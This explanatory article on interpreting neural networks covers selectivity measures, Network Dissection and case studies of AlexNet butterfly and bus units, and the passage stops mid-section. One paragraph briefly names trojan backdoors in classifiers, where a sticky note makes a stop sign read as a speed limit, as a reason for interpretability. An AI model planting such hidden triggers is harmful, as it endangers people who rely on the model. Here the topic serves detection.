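# Explaining what a neural network has learned by finding which units respond to which classes

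## What it means to explain a network by its responses to classes

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which an automatic procedure sets from examples. Nobody writes down what each weight is for, so the finished network comes without an account of how it works. One way to get such an account is to show the network many inputs of known kinds and record which of its internal components become active for each kind. If a component is active for photographs of stop signs and inactive for other photographs, a researcher may conclude that the network has learned to detect stop signs and that this component detects them. A class-level explanation describes what a network has learned by listing which components respond to which kinds of input.

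The approach comes from neuroscience. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel placed microelectrodes in the visual cortex of cats and found cells that fired for lines at particular angles (retold in *Wider Than the Sky*). Such recordings reflected the view that the single neuron is the functional unit of the nervous system. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues, 2022) describes how part of the field has since turned to whole populations of cells.

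### How a classifier learns from labels

Most of the evidence on class-level explanations comes from image classifiers. A classifier takes an image as a grid of pixel values and returns one score for each class, a labelled category of inputs such as "stop sign". Language models usually have no fixed list of labels, so researchers use groups of inputs such as texts in French.

Training starts from a collection of images that people have labelled and from weights with random values. For each image the network computes scores $v_1, \dots, v_K$, one for each of the $K$ classes. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

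$$p_s = \frac{e^{v_s}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{v_j}}$$

*Deep Learning* (2018), an introduction for mathematicians, describes the aim of training as forcing the value for the correct label as close to one as possible. The usual measure of failure, the loss, is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the softmax value for the correct class. With three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax values are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is 0.41 if the correct class has the score of 2, and 2.41 if it has the score of 0. The label enters the calculation only at the end, when the loss is computed. The training procedure then works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over the collection many times.

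The hidden layers sit between the pixels and the scores. Each one computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Networks have hidden layers because computing each score as a single weighted sum of the pixels relies on an assumption that the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls "strong". With a single sum, for instance, making one pixel redder would always move the "stop sign" score in the same direction, whatever the rest of the picture shows.

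A unit is one internal component whose output a researcher can record, and its activation is its output for one input. In the simplest networks, a unit is a neuron and its activation is a single number. In a convolutional network, long the standard design for images, a small grid of weights slides across the picture and produces a number at every position. These numbers form a feature map, and researchers commonly count the whole map as one unit because the same weights produce all of it. To compare classes, they still need one number per image. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, average the map's values after applying the nonlinear function.

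The output layer has one unit for each class, and the task requires each unit to respond most strongly to its own class. Training raises the "stop sign" output for stop signs and lowers it for everything else, so finding that this unit responds to stop signs shows only that the classifier works. Leavitt and Morcos therefore exclude the output layer from their analysis.

*Machine Learning and Quantum Devices* (2021), a set of lecture notes, describes a small network for handwritten digits with 784 inputs, 30 hidden units and 10 outputs. Each output is assigned a digit from the start, but the loss does not assign digits to the hidden units, and many different divisions of labour among them could give the same accuracy. If a hidden unit is active only for sevens, that is a fact about this particular network that the task did not guarantee. Such a finding should be less surprising in later layers,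 since the last hidden layer has to hold the classes in a form that one more weighted sum can separate.

### Four claims about one unit

Suppose a network sorts photographs of traffic signs into four classes: stop signs, white speed limits, blue direction signs and yellow warnings. A researcher finds a hidden unit whose average activation is 8 for stop signs and below 1 for each of the other classes, and names it the stop-sign unit. What the unit in fact computes is roughly how much red the picture contains, and stop signs happen to be the only red signs in the collection. (The example is invented, numbers included.) The name could stand for any of four claims:

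- **Response claim:** the unit is more active for stop signs than for the other classes.
- **Information claim:** the class can be read off the unit's activation, so that someone who saw only this number could tell whether the picture shows a stop sign.
- **Use claim:** the network's output for "stop sign" depends on the unit.
- **Origin claim:** the unit behaves this way because of particular training data, here the photographs of stop signs.

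The response claim needs the least evidence. A researcher runs labelled images through the network, preferably ones not used in training, and compares the unit's activations between classes, for example with a selectivity index that puts the difference on a scale from 0 to 1. The red unit passes this test, so the response claim about it is true, but only for these four classes. If the collection had included no-entry signs, which are also red, the unit would have responded to them too, and its name would have looked wrong. Vaccari and colleagues raise the same worry about brains, where a neuron may seem selective for one feature only because nobody has tested it on enough others.

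A unit can respond very differently to a class and still make the class hard to read from its activation. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 photographs show stop signs. The unit is active for 90 of those 100 (90 per cent), and also for 90 of the 900 others (10 per cent), because of red cars and brick walls in the background. This is a strong preference, but anyone who guesses "stop sign" whenever the unit is active will be right only half the time. To support the information claim, a researcher has to fix a rule for turning the activation into a guess, apply it to fresh images and count the errors. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates two grades of success. In the lower grade, some decoder (a rule that predicts the property from the activations) does better than a prediction that ignores the network. In the higher grade, a decoder of a stated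 kind recovers the property to within a stated error. The unit in the example easily reaches the lower grade, since stop signs appear in half the photographs that activate it but only one in ten overall. Whether it reaches the higher grade depends on the error that the researcher will accept.

A decoder that is itself a trained model, usually called a probe, can also score well by memorising. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard for language models, which is to train the same probe on random labels and see how well it does.

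The four claims are ordered by the evidence they require, but they do not form a strict chain of implication. For example, a unit that was inactive for stop signs and active for everything else would fail the response claim but perfectly satisfy the information claim. Shi and colleagues give a similar caveat about their own six-level scale.

The information an activation carries also doesn't determine what the activation represents. In the four-class collection, redness and stop signs nearly always occur together, so the activation is informative about both. In *Use and usability*, a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. If correlation were enough for representation, such a cell would represent an edge in the image, the boundary of an object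 and a piece of texture all at once.

The use claim is about what later layers do with the unit's activation. The weights leading out of the unit may be close to zero, or the later layers may rely on other units that respond to the octagonal shape or the lettering. Baker and colleagues point out that a state can hold relevant information in an easily readable form and still play no causal role in the system. Correlation with the network's output doesn't establish use either. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that refuses a request, in which activations at one layer may predict the refusal only because something in an earlier layer drives both. In the traffic-sign network, an earlier unit that detects red could feed the so-called stop-sign unit and, by a separate route, the output. The stop-sign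 unit's activation would then predict the answer "stop sign" very well, even though removing the unit would not change the output.

An intervention can support the claim that the network uses the unit. The standard intervention is ablation, which means fixing the unit's activation at a constant, usually zero, and observing what the network loses. If ablation lowers the probability of "stop sign" from 0.95 to 0.40 on pictures of stop signs, the network depends on the unit, at least for pictures like these. If the probability doesn't fall, the result is harder to interpret because, as Leavitt and Morcos note, several units may carry the same property and compensate for the missing one.

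Ablating the unit would produce the same drop whether it detected stop signs or red, so even a clear drop does not show that the unit is named correctly. To tell which it detects, a researcher has to test the two separately, with a grey stop sign and a red no-entry sign. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a language-model neuron for the word "blue", and requires that the neuron is strongly active where the word occurs, that it stays near zero elsewhere, and that manipulating it moves the output towards or away from blue-related concepts. A unit named for stop signs that actually detected red would fail the second condition, because it would also respond to other red objects.

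Philosophers also distinguish between information and use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses two criteria from Harding (2023), under which a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property and the system uses that information for its task. All of these schemes concern a finished network. The origin claim is about the network's history, so studying the finished network cannot fully establish it.

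For example, even if the network does use the red unit, that unit might respond to red because the training photographs contained red stop signs, because red cars appeared in the background of other classes, or because its random starting weights happened to favour the red channel of the image and training barely changed them. The direct test is to change the data and train again. If a similar unit appears in a network trained without stop signs, stop signs were not needed to produce it. The comparison takes some care, since the same function may appear in a different unit of the retrained network or be spread over several.

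In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) run this kind of test on components of language models. They first estimate mathematically how much each training sample influenced a given component. To test whether that influence is causal, they retrain with the most influential samples removed or repeated, keeping the random seeds and data order fixed. They then compare the result with removing or repeating the same number of random samples. This takes far more computation than recording activations, which probably explains why claims about a component's origin so often rest on evidence of what it responds to.

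### Why people want such explanations, and why others doubt them

People want class-level explanations mostly because accuracy may not show how a classifier gets its answers. *AI Model Utilization Measurements For Finding Class Encoding Patterns* (2022) gives the example of a yellow sticky note on a stop sign that makes a tampered model read it as a 65 mph speed limit. Such a model contains a trojan, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present, so ordinary test images will not reveal it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) repeats the argument that not knowing how a model encodes classes is a safety threat to self-driving cars. A second use is to catch a network that relies on the background, such as one that recognises stop signs by the road markings at junctions. A third is to audit training data, where researchers hope to trace an unwanted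 response to the images that caused it and remove them. The response claim alone serves none of these purposes. A trojan matters because the network uses it, and an audit needs the origin claim. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) lists practical advantages of reading units directly. Researchers do not need a second trained model to interpret the network, they can remove units to test what they do because the units are the network's own, and they can repeat the reading on other inputs or on another model of the same design.

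The first doubt is about choosing the single unit as the thing to explain. In a local code, each thing has its own unit, but in a distributed code, each thing corresponds to a pattern across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) mentions the extreme case of four on/off neurons that encode sixteen stimuli. If the stimuli were sixteen kinds of traffic sign, every neuron would be on for eight of them, so none would single out stop signs. A search for a stop-sign unit would find nothing, even though the four neurons together would identify every sign without error.

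A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. The word "unrelated", from the definition in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), excludes a unit that responds to many views of one object. The red unit is not polysemantic either, because it responds to one thing and merely has the wrong name. Better test images can correct that name, but a unit that responded to both stop signs and dog faces would have no single correct name. A well-known case in the brain is the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", which became famous as a cell for one actress. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that the same cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

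Distributed codes and polysemantic units often occur together, but neither requires the other. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a hypothetical model with 100 neurons, each of which represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Every neuron is polysemantic, but no feature is distributed across several neurons.

Units can be polysemantic because a network has too few neurons. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) explains that a network with more independent concepts than neurons cannot give each concept a direction at right angles to all the others, so some concepts have to share neurons. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. Shi and colleagues describe another cause, which can occur even when there are enough neurons. If two features each lie along their own neuron, rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes both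 neurons respond to both features, although no information is lost and the features remain as separate as before. The confusion then comes from reading the network one neuron at a time.

In the position paper *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos argue that a unit's intuitive meaning encourages researchers to assume, usually without checking, that the unit is responsible for a clearly bounded part of the task and that it is typical of the network. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) contrast a "cat neuron", active only for pictures of cats, with a "confusing neuron" whose responses to a burger, a giraffe, a house and a plane follow no visible rule. Explanations feature the cat neuron regardless of how much it contributes to the task.

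*Calibrated concept profiles* reports that, partly for these reasons, the field has largely moved from interpreting neurons to training a second model on the activations and interpreting that instead. The best-known of these methods are sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of a few learned directions. The label then goes to a learned direction instead of a neuron, but the four claims apply in the same way. Shi and colleagues address the claim about use, noting that a network does not necessarily use a feature that a verbal description fits well.

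## Measuring how selective a unit is for a class

Saying that a unit is more active for one class than for the others does not specify how much more active it is. Researchers measure this difference in several ways, and the results can disagree sharply for the same unit. For example, one hidden unit in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, scores 0.98 out of 1 for monarch butterflies on one common measure, yet it does not respond at all to 72 of the 1,241 butterfly photographs in the collection. Calling a unit "highly selective" therefore means little without naming the measure used.

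### Averages and strongest responses

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted the selectivity index from neuroscience. They average a unit's activation over all the test images of each class, pick the class with the highest average, and compare it with the average for all the other classes:

$$\text{selectivity index} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

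Here $\mu_{max}$ is the average for the top class and $\mu_{-max}$ the average for the rest. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a unit that is active for only one. This scale requires activations that are never negative, so researchers compute the index after the ReLU. Leavitt and Morcos add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero for dead units, which never become active.

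An index of $s$ means that the top class has $(1+s)/(1-s)$ times the average activation of the rest, so an index of 0.6 is a fourfold ratio and an index of 0.92 is a 24-fold ratio. When there are many classes, a unit can have a high index and still respond to dozens of them. For example, a unit that responds equally to 40 classes out of 1,000 and never to the other 960 has an index of 0.92, because the 39 extra classes hardly raise the average over the 999 classes other than the top one.

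The index also misses units that carry information about many classes. Morcos and colleagues note that a unit with a little information about every class would score low. For example, a unit's activation might always be close to 1 for the first of ten classes, 2 for the second, and so on up to 10. The class could be identified from the activation, but the index would be only 0.33, because the highest class average is 10 and the average of the others is 5.

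A different measure ignores averages and looks only at the images that activate the unit most:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{images of the class among the 60 most activating images}}{60}$$

The number 60 comes from *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014). Paid workers saw the 60 images that most strongly activated a unit, cropped to the regions that activated it, then named a common theme and marked the images that did not fit. About 60 per cent of the units in each layer had a precision above 75 per cent. This is not the share of units that respond to one class, because workers could name any theme, including "blue" or "vertical lines". Later studies that use class labels instead of workers' themes apply a stricter test, which they also call precision.

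Precision is high when a unit's strongest responses are all to images of one class. It doesn't measure how the unit responds to the rest of the collection, which may be hundreds of thousands of images.

### Information and detection

Mutual information measures how much the activation reveals about the class, whichever class that is. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, sort each activation into one of a few bins, usually just "active" and "inactive", and compute

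$$I(T;Y) = H(T) - H(T \mid Y), \qquad H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$$

where $T$ is the bin and $Y$ the class. The entropy $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the bin before one knows the class, and $H(T \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The ten-class unit above would get the highest possible score if the bins were fine enough.

A unit that singles out one class among many scores low, as Amjad and colleagues point out. With 1,000 equally common classes, a unit that is active for every image of one class and for nothing else has a mutual information of only 0.011 bits. A unit that is active for exactly half of the classes scores a full bit, although nobody would name it after a class. For this reason they propose another measure, the largest value over all classes of

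$$D_{KL}\big(P(T \mid Y=y)\,\|\,P(T)\big) = \sum_t p(t \mid y)\log_2\frac{p(t \mid y)}{p(t)}$$

which is large when the unit behaves very differently for one class than it does overall. The one-class unit scores about 10 bits on it.

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* defines another selectivity score based on mutual information. A unit's surprisal for concept $j$ is $-\log p_j$, where $p_j$ is the fraction of all units that have at least as much mutual information with the concept as that unit does. The unit's selectivity for the concept is this surprisal divided by the sum of its surprisals for all concepts. Knauer and Rodner applied the score to TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables, using diagnostic codes from emergency departments as the concepts. Most units were not selective, the highest value was 0.73, and the best pair of unit and concept was statistically significant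 in two of four tasks. They warn that the score tends to rise when the list of concepts gets shorter, so values from different lists are not comparable.

Two further measures treat the unit as a detector that fires when its activation exceeds a threshold. Recall is the share of the class's images that make it fire, and specificity is the share of all other images that do not.

$$\text{informedness} = \text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

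The false-positive rate is one minus the specificity, so informedness is recall minus the false-positive rate. It is 0 for a unit that fires at the same rate for the class and for everything else, and 1 for a perfect detector. Researchers usually report the maximum over all classes and thresholds. Informedness does not depend on how common the class is, which can be an advantage or a drawback. The unit in the earlier example, which was active for 90 of 100 stop signs and 90 of 900 other photographs, has an informedness of 0.8, even though half of the photographs that activate it are not stop signs.

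Recall at perfect precision is far stricter. It sets the threshold just above the strongest response to any image outside the class:

$$\text{recall at perfect precision} = \frac{\text{images of the class that exceed every image outside it}}{\text{all images of the class}}$$

A score of 1 means the unit separates the class completely from all other classes. But because the threshold depends on one image, a single photograph of a flower bed with an unlabelled butterfly could reduce an otherwise high score to 0. A less strict version allows 5 per cent of the images above the threshold to come from other classes.

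Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether 18 measures can detect a wrong description of a unit. In one test they deleted a random half of the correct labels for a unit, which should lower the score on a sound measure. A rescaled form of informedness, which they call inverse balanced accuracy, dropped noticeably for only 64 per cent of units, and the plain difference between the two averages did so for 60 per cent. The missed drops come from rare classes. For example, deleting half of the 1,241 labels for a perfect butterfly unit turns about 620 real butterflies into false positives, but because there are some 720,000 other images, informedness falls only from 1 to 0.999.

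Measures that combine precision and recall passed this test and also the opposite one, in which Oikarinen and colleagues added wrong labels. The best known is the F1-score, $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the precision over everything above the threshold (not just the top 60) and $R$ is the recall. Ordinary correlation between activations and labels also passed, and it worked best of all the measures for picking out the right description of units whose function was already known. Passing shows only that a measure is sensitive to large errors in the labels.

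Some measures need no labels at all. Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, use sparseness alongside the selectivity index:

$$\text{sparseness} = \frac{1 - \left(\sum_k r_k\right)^2 / \left(N\sum_k r_k^2\right)}{1 - 1/N}$$

where $r_k$ is the response to image $k$ out of $N$. It is 1 if only one image activates the unit and 0 if all images do so equally. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardised activation minus 3. High values indicate a unit that is mostly quiet and occasionally very active. In both a family of language models (Pythia) and a family of vision models (OpenCLIP), kurtosis rose with model size for "Rosetta neurons", which have close counterparts in other networks, and stayed roughly flat or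 fell for the rest. Neither measure reveals what the unit responds to, so a high value can support the response claim for a class only after someone has checked which inputs are the active ones.

### The supposed butterfly detector in AlexNet

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied most of these measures to the same units. They ran about 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, through a trained AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. Leaving out the misclassified photographs probably makes the units look more selective. They recorded 233 feature maps in the last convolutional layer (conv5), and 2,738 units in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7, the two hidden layers that follow.

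The measures gave very different results. In fc7, 1,487 units, or two thirds, had a selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. No unit in any of the three layers separated a class completely. The best recall at perfect precision was 0.08, for an fc7 unit that responds most strongly to monarch butterflies. This unit has a selectivity index of 0.90 and a precision of 0.97, yet at least one photograph of something else activated it more strongly than 92 per cent of the butterflies did.

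The measures do not rank the units in a similar order. The correlation between the index and precision was 0.38, and informedness correlated with either of them at only about 0.15. The unit with the highest index (0.94) had a precision of 0.11, computed here over the top 100 images. Another unit had an index of 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common class among the images it responded to most strongly was the orangutan. It was fairly typical for a unit's top two classes to have similar indices. In fc7 the average index was 0.848 for the top class and 0.831 for the runner-up, so a high index is little reason to name a unit after its top class alone.

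Gale and colleagues examine unit 1199 in fc6 most closely. Of the 60 photographs that activate it most, 59 show monarch butterflies, a precision of 0.98. Its index is 0.92. It counts as a monarch butterfly detector under Zhou and colleagues' 75 per cent criterion.

The index is high largely because the unit's activation is exactly zero for 596,734 photographs, or 83 per cent of the collection. Its average activation is 39.2 for butterflies, so a 24-fold ratio implies an average of about 1.6 for everything else. Among the photographs that do activate the unit, the ratio is only about four to one, which corresponds to an index of roughly 0.6. The paper does not report these ratios, but they follow from its published counts. Gale and colleagues show with made-up data that a unit that responds to a single image has a perfect index of 1.0. By contrast, a unit that is highly active for every class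 but slightly more so for one has an index of 0.06, even though all of its strongest responses belong to that class.

The precision of 0.98 also leaves out how the unit responds to most butterflies. Gale and colleagues point out that only 59 of the 1,241 butterflies, about 5 per cent, lie above the threshold set by the 60 most activating photographs. That figure is weaker evidence against selectivity than it looks, because no more than 60 photographs can lie above the threshold, so even a perfect butterfly unit would reach only 5 per cent. Stronger evidence is that butterflies appear at every level of activation from the maximum of 95 down to zero, and 72 of them, or 5.8 per cent, do not activate the unit at all.

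### What a rare class does to the false alarms

At the threshold that maximises its informedness, the same unit scores 0.82. Gale and colleagues add that more than 99 per cent of the photographs above this threshold are false alarms, meaning that they do not show butterflies. This percentage depends heavily on how rare butterflies are. It differs from the false-alarm rate, which they define as the share of non-butterflies that lie above the threshold. With an informedness of 0.82, that rate cannot exceed 18 per cent.

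Monarch butterflies make up 1,241 of the 721,536 photographs, or about 0.17 per cent. Suppose that a unit fires for 90 per cent of the butterflies and for 8 per cent of everything else, which gives an informedness of 0.82. The table shows what happens per 100,000 photographs as the class becomes rarer. (The calculation is not from the paper, and the two rates are assumptions chosen to match the reported informedness.)

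| Share of butterflies in the collection | Correct firings | False alarms | Share of firings that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (four equal classes) | 22,500 | 6,000 | 21% |
| 10% (ten equal classes) | 9,000 | 7,200 | 44% |
| 1% | 900 | 7,920 | 90% |
| 0.172% (as in Gale and colleagues) | 155 | 7,986 | 98% |

The unit is the same in every row. It would seem a decent detector in a collection with four classes, but among 1,000 classes it is wrong about 98 per cent of the time it fires. Most of the "over 99 per cent" therefore reflects the rarity of the class. A unit that fired at random would be wrong 99.8 per cent of the time, so a butterfly is about eleven times as likely when the unit in the table fires as when a random one does.

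The published figure of over 99 per cent is also slightly too high. Since 72 butterflies give zero activation, recall is at most 94.2 per cent, so an informedness of 0.82 means the false-positive rate is at most about 12.2 per cent. Even at that rate, 98.7 per cent of the firings would be wrong. The paper may have counted any activation above zero as firing, which would give a figure above 99 per cent. The difference is small and does not affect Gale and colleagues' main point.

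The class's rarity does not fully account for the unit's false alarms, however. Every class in ImageNet is about this rare, so anything that picks out one class on its own needs a very low false-positive rate. With a recall of 90 per cent, correct firings outnumber false alarms only if the false-positive rate is below 0.16 per cent, about fifty times lower than the 8 per cent in the example. The network as a whole achieves this, since it classified all of these photographs correctly, but no single hidden unit needs to, because later layers can combine many weak indications.

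Gale and colleagues say that what counts as a "detector" is a question of terminology. The strictest standard requires perfect recall and perfect specificity. They also describe a middle standard, which requires some threshold at which the unit has more hits than either misses or false alarms, and they reject the word for a unit with 8 per cent recall at perfect precision. The middle standard seems the most sensible because it is close to what a reader would expect the word to mean, provided that the researcher states which collection it refers to. Unit 1199 does not meet this standard at either of the thresholds that the paper discusses. At the top-60 threshold it misses 95 per cent of the butterflies, and at the informedness threshold its false alarms greatly outnumber its hits.

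A unit that fails this standard can still respond more to one class than to most others. Unit 1199 clearly does so for monarch butterflies, and Gale and colleagues suggest that it responds to some unknown feature that is more common in these butterflies than in other classes. They found the same pattern in two later networks, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, where units that the labelling method Network Dissection had identified as bus detectors responded more to buses but detected them poorly.

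### Selectivity by depth and under batch normalization

Hidden units near the output are generally more class-selective than units near the input. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, studied this in VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers that was trained on ImageNet. Their class selectivity index shares its name with the one above but has a different formula:

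$$\gamma = \frac{N - M}{N - 1}$$

where $N$ is the number of most activating images, here 100, and $M$ is the number of classes among them. It is 1 if all 100 images belong to one class and 0 if each belongs to a different one.

Rafegas and colleagues report no class selectivity in the shallow layers, although they mention a unit for digital clocks in the second. About 5 per cent of units in the third layer were quite selective, and more than half in the fifth had an index above 0.6, though a unit can reach that value with about 40 classes among the 100 images. The share of units sensitive to colour fell from 40 per cent in the first layer to around 20 per cent in the deeper ones. It is therefore quite plausible that a deep unit that looks selective for stop signs is responding to red.

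The index based on averages also rises with depth. Morcos and colleagues found this in networks trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Kanda and colleagues report medians of 0.90 and 0.91 for fc6 and fc7 in AlexNet and much lower values in the first four convolutional layers. They used only the five best-classified images per class, which may raise the values somewhat because an average over five images can be high by chance. Their example of a non-selective unit still has an index of 0.71, so a unit with a seemingly high index can be one of the less selective units in its layer.

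The trend develops during training. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues followed ResNet-50, a deeper network, as it trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply at all depths during the first epoch (one pass through the training images). Over the next few epochs, it fell in the early and middle parts of the network but stayed high in the last part.

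Each layer computes its output from the previous layer alone, so it cannot contain more information about the class than the previous layer did. Individual units can still become more selective with depth. Amjad and colleagues found that the mutual information of individual units generally increased with depth in small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, though the pattern was less clear for CIFAR-10. Recognising the class in early layers requires looking at several units together, while single units in later layers provide more information about it. Amjad and colleagues infer that units increasingly repeat one another in later layers.

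Selectivity also depends on how the network was trained. Batch normalization rescales each unit's values across a batch of images to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and shift. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalization. A large fraction of feature maps had a high selectivity index in the networks trained without it. Adding batch normalization substantially lowered the index but raised mutual information. Morcos and colleagues conclude that batch normalization discourages units that specialise in one class and encourages units with information about several.

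A simpler cause may explain part of both changes. Normalization usually comes before the ReLU and tends to keep a unit's values on both sides of zero, so the unit is active for a fair share of the images. A unit that is active more often has a higher average for the other classes, which lowers the index, and a higher entropy, which allows more mutual information. AlexNet is older than batch normalization, so networks that use batch normalization may not have the very high index values found in AlexNet's later layers.

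## Labelling units with classes, parts or concepts and testing the labels

Gale and colleagues did not identify the feature that makes unit 1199 in AlexNet respond to monarch butterflies. It could be a colour, a texture or the shape of a wing. Comparing the unit's responses across the 1,000 ImageNet classes cannot identify the feature, because the only labels available are class names. Other researchers have therefore labelled each unit with the best-fitting word from a wider vocabulary, which includes parts, materials and textures as well as whole objects. For many hidden units, the best word is not the name of a class.

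### Comparing activation maps with labelled pixels

The best-known method comes from Bau, Zhou and colleagues, in *Network Dissection*. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. A black pixel on a cat's leg, for example, counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The method treats each unit's feature map as an attempt to outline a concept:

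1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's activation at every position of its map.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5 per cent of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels where it reaches the threshold.
4. For every concept, compare the marked pixels $M$ with the pixels $L$ that have the concept's label, and compute the intersection over union (IoU) across the collection:

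$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

5. If the highest IoU is above 0.04, label the unit with that concept.

An IoU of 1 would mean that the unit marks exactly the pixels that show the concept, so 0.04 is a low threshold. If the marked and labelled regions are equally large overall, an IoU of 0.04 means that less than 8 per cent of the marked pixels show the concept. For a concept that covers 0.5 per cent of all pixels, this is still about fifteen times the overlap expected by chance. The score is also limited for common concepts, because each unit marks so few pixels. If a concept covers 5 per cent of all pixels, even a unit that marks only pixels showing that concept cannot score above 0.10. (These calculations are not from the paper.) Among the examples that Bau and colleagues show, the best "train" unit in ResNet-152 scores 0.29, and the best "house" unit in VGG-16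 scores 0.07.

To check the labels, they showed people the 15 images that most strongly activated each unit, with the active regions highlighted, and asked whether a given phrase described most of those regions. The network was an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of scene photographs. The table covers all five convolutional layers, and its last column can be calculated from the others.

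| Layer | Units | Units with a human description that raters confirmed | Share of these whose Network Dissection label raters accepted | Accepted labels as a share of all units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 57 | 37% | 22% |
| conv2 | 256 | 126 | 56% | 28% |
| conv3 | 384 | 247 | 54% | 35% |
| conv4 | 384 | 258 | 59% | 40% |
| conv5 | 256 | 194 | 71% | 54% |

Colours and textures dominate the labels in the first two layers, and labels for objects and parts are more common in conv5. The network learned to classify only scenes, such as kitchens, yet some of its conv5 units match beds and cars. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, conv5 includes units labelled "wheel", "leg" and "cat", and people described the "cat" unit as responding to animal faces in general. Wheels, legs and animal faces occur in many ImageNet classes, so a class name would be too narrow for any of these units.

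The label also depends on the vocabulary. Network Dissection labelled one conv4 unit "chequered" where people saw windows, and a unit whose concept is missing from Broden will get a low score or an approximate name. Bau and colleagues also counted how many different concepts a layer's units match. ResNet-152 matched the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. When they rotated the axes of AlexNet's conv5, a control discussed later, the count fell by 80 per cent.

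Some researchers label units with logical combinations of concepts, such as "water OR river", which suit units that respond to several things. There are too many combinations to try, so the usual search keeps only the most promising ones at each step. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) developed a search guaranteed to find the best combination of the permitted form. They found that when concepts overlapped, 10 to 40 per cent of the labels from the usual search were not the best available.

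### Units labelled "bus"

Gale and colleagues checked units that Network Dissection had labelled "bus". There were 25 in a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, 17 in a GoogLeNet trained on the scene collection Places-365, and 7 in a VGG-16 trained on Places-365. They ran 100,000 ImageNet photographs through the networks, including 300 from the three bus classes (school bus, trolleybus and minibus). The table shows the unit with the highest IoU for "bus" in each network.

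| Network | IoU | Average activation, buses / other images | Share that activate the unit at all, buses / other images | Buses among the 100 most activating images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.11 | 72.5 / 22.8 | 99% / 82% | 0 |
| GoogLeNet, Places-365 | 0.17 | 41.0 / 11.8 | 100% / 91% | 27 |
| VGG-16, Places-365 | 0.15 | 131.9 / 16.1 | 99% / 64% | 45 |

All three units respond more to buses on average, so the response claim is true of them. Only 0.3 per cent of the photographs were of buses, so 45 buses in the top 100 is about 150 times the chance rate. But most of the strongest responses are to something else, and in the first network all of them are. None of the 49 units had more than 58 buses in its top 100, and for 20 of them the four example pictures on the Network Dissection website included no buses.

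The comparison is somewhat unfair to Network Dissection, which scored the units on different images and pixel by pixel. ImageNet has one label per photograph, so a street scene with a bus in the background may not count as a bus. This is unlikely to explain why none of the top 100 images counted as a bus. The first unit probably responds to some feature that buses share with other things, but Gale and colleagues did not try to find out which.

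### What people recognise in synthetic images

Activation maximization avoids a fixed vocabulary because the researcher generates images that activate a unit as strongly as possible and looks at what they show. Gale and colleagues used a generator that also favours realistic images, and made 100 images for each of 256 conv5 units, 2,048 fc6 units and 995 output units in AlexNet. Five or six people judged whether the images in each set of 100 had an object, animal or place in common. They had to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture.

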